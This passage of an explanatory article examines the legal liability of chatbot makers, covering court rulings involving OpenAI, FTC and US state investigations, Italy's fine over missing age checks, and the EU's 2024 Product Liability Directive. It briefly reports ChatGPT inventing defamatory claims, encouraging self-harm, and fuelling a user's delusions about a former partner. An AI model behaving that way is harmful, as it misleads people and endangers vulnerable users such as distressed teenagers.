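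OpenAI has won one case in which it relied on its terms. Radio host Mark Walters sued the company for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to financial misconduct. OpenAI argued, among other things, that its terms warn users about invented facts, according to Ballard Spahr (2024). A Georgia judge ruled for the company in May 2025, as Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025) reports. The victory may not help OpenAI much in the suicide cases, because a warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes can stop a reader from believing a false claim but does little to protect a distressed teenager from encouragement to harm himself.

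Two rulings from April 2026 concern adults, and neither settles liability. In one, a federal judge refused to pause the Soelberg estate's case because he had "substantial doubt" that the ongoing state proceedings would resolve everything in the federal case (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

In the other case, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended until at least 6 May. His former girlfriend alleged that ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her and that he would use it to plan threats, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Though temporary, the order shows that a court can make a chatbot company exclude a particular adult once someone has identified the danger.

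### Investigations and Italy's fine

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they protect minors who use chatbots as companions. It asked, among other things, how they enforce their own age restrictions. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study industries, so they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

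The FTC's later investigation is more serious for the companies. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. A subpoena requires a company to hand over evidence and can lead to a lawsuit, but it is not a finding of wrongdoing.

Several states were also investigating OpenAI by June 2026. New York and California led the inquiry, which covers children, teenagers, older people and other vulnerable users, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" (Fortune, 2026).

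In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because ChatGPT did not check ages even though OpenAI's terms set a minimum of 13. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country, and the authority let it return about a month later, once OpenAI had started asking users there to confirm their age.

In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million for several violations, including the lack of an adequate age check. The authority rejected the idea that stating a minimum age in the terms of use was enough. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it, so the decision is not a settled rule.

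### The EU's new liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024) applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but they don't have to prove that the maker was careless.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the particular needs of its intended group of users. According to the directive's introductory text, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and the behaviour of children is given as an example. A 12-year-old who enters a false birth date to use a popular chatbot seems to fit that description well.

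The directive also bars a company from using a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person, so a clause like OpenAI's "at your sole risk" wouldn't protect it against a claim under the directive. Warnings alone don't make a defective product safe. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault, and national courts will have to decide how much to blame a child for lying about her age.

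Unlike the AI Act's main duties on foreseeable misuse, these rules don't depend on whether a system is high-risk, so they can apply to a general-purpose chatbot that somebody uses as a friend. Death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm are serious enough to count, but feeling lonelier after months of talking to a chatbot would not be.

A defect could be difficult to prove because the company holds most of the evidence about its classifiers and safety tests. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely, though the company may then try to disprove it.

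The directive is less clear about chatbot replies. It counts software as a product but excludes information, so a company could argue that a harmful reply is merely information, like a passage in an e-book. A claimant could answer that the defect is in the software that produced the reply, for example because it kept encouraging a user after detecting a crisis.

The start date could also cause disputes. The EU's older liability rules still apply to products placed on the market before 9 December, and ChatGPT has been available since 2022. But a substantial modification can bring software under the new directive, even if the company delivers it as an update. A court may therefore have to establish which version of the chatbot a person was using and how much it differed from the previous one.
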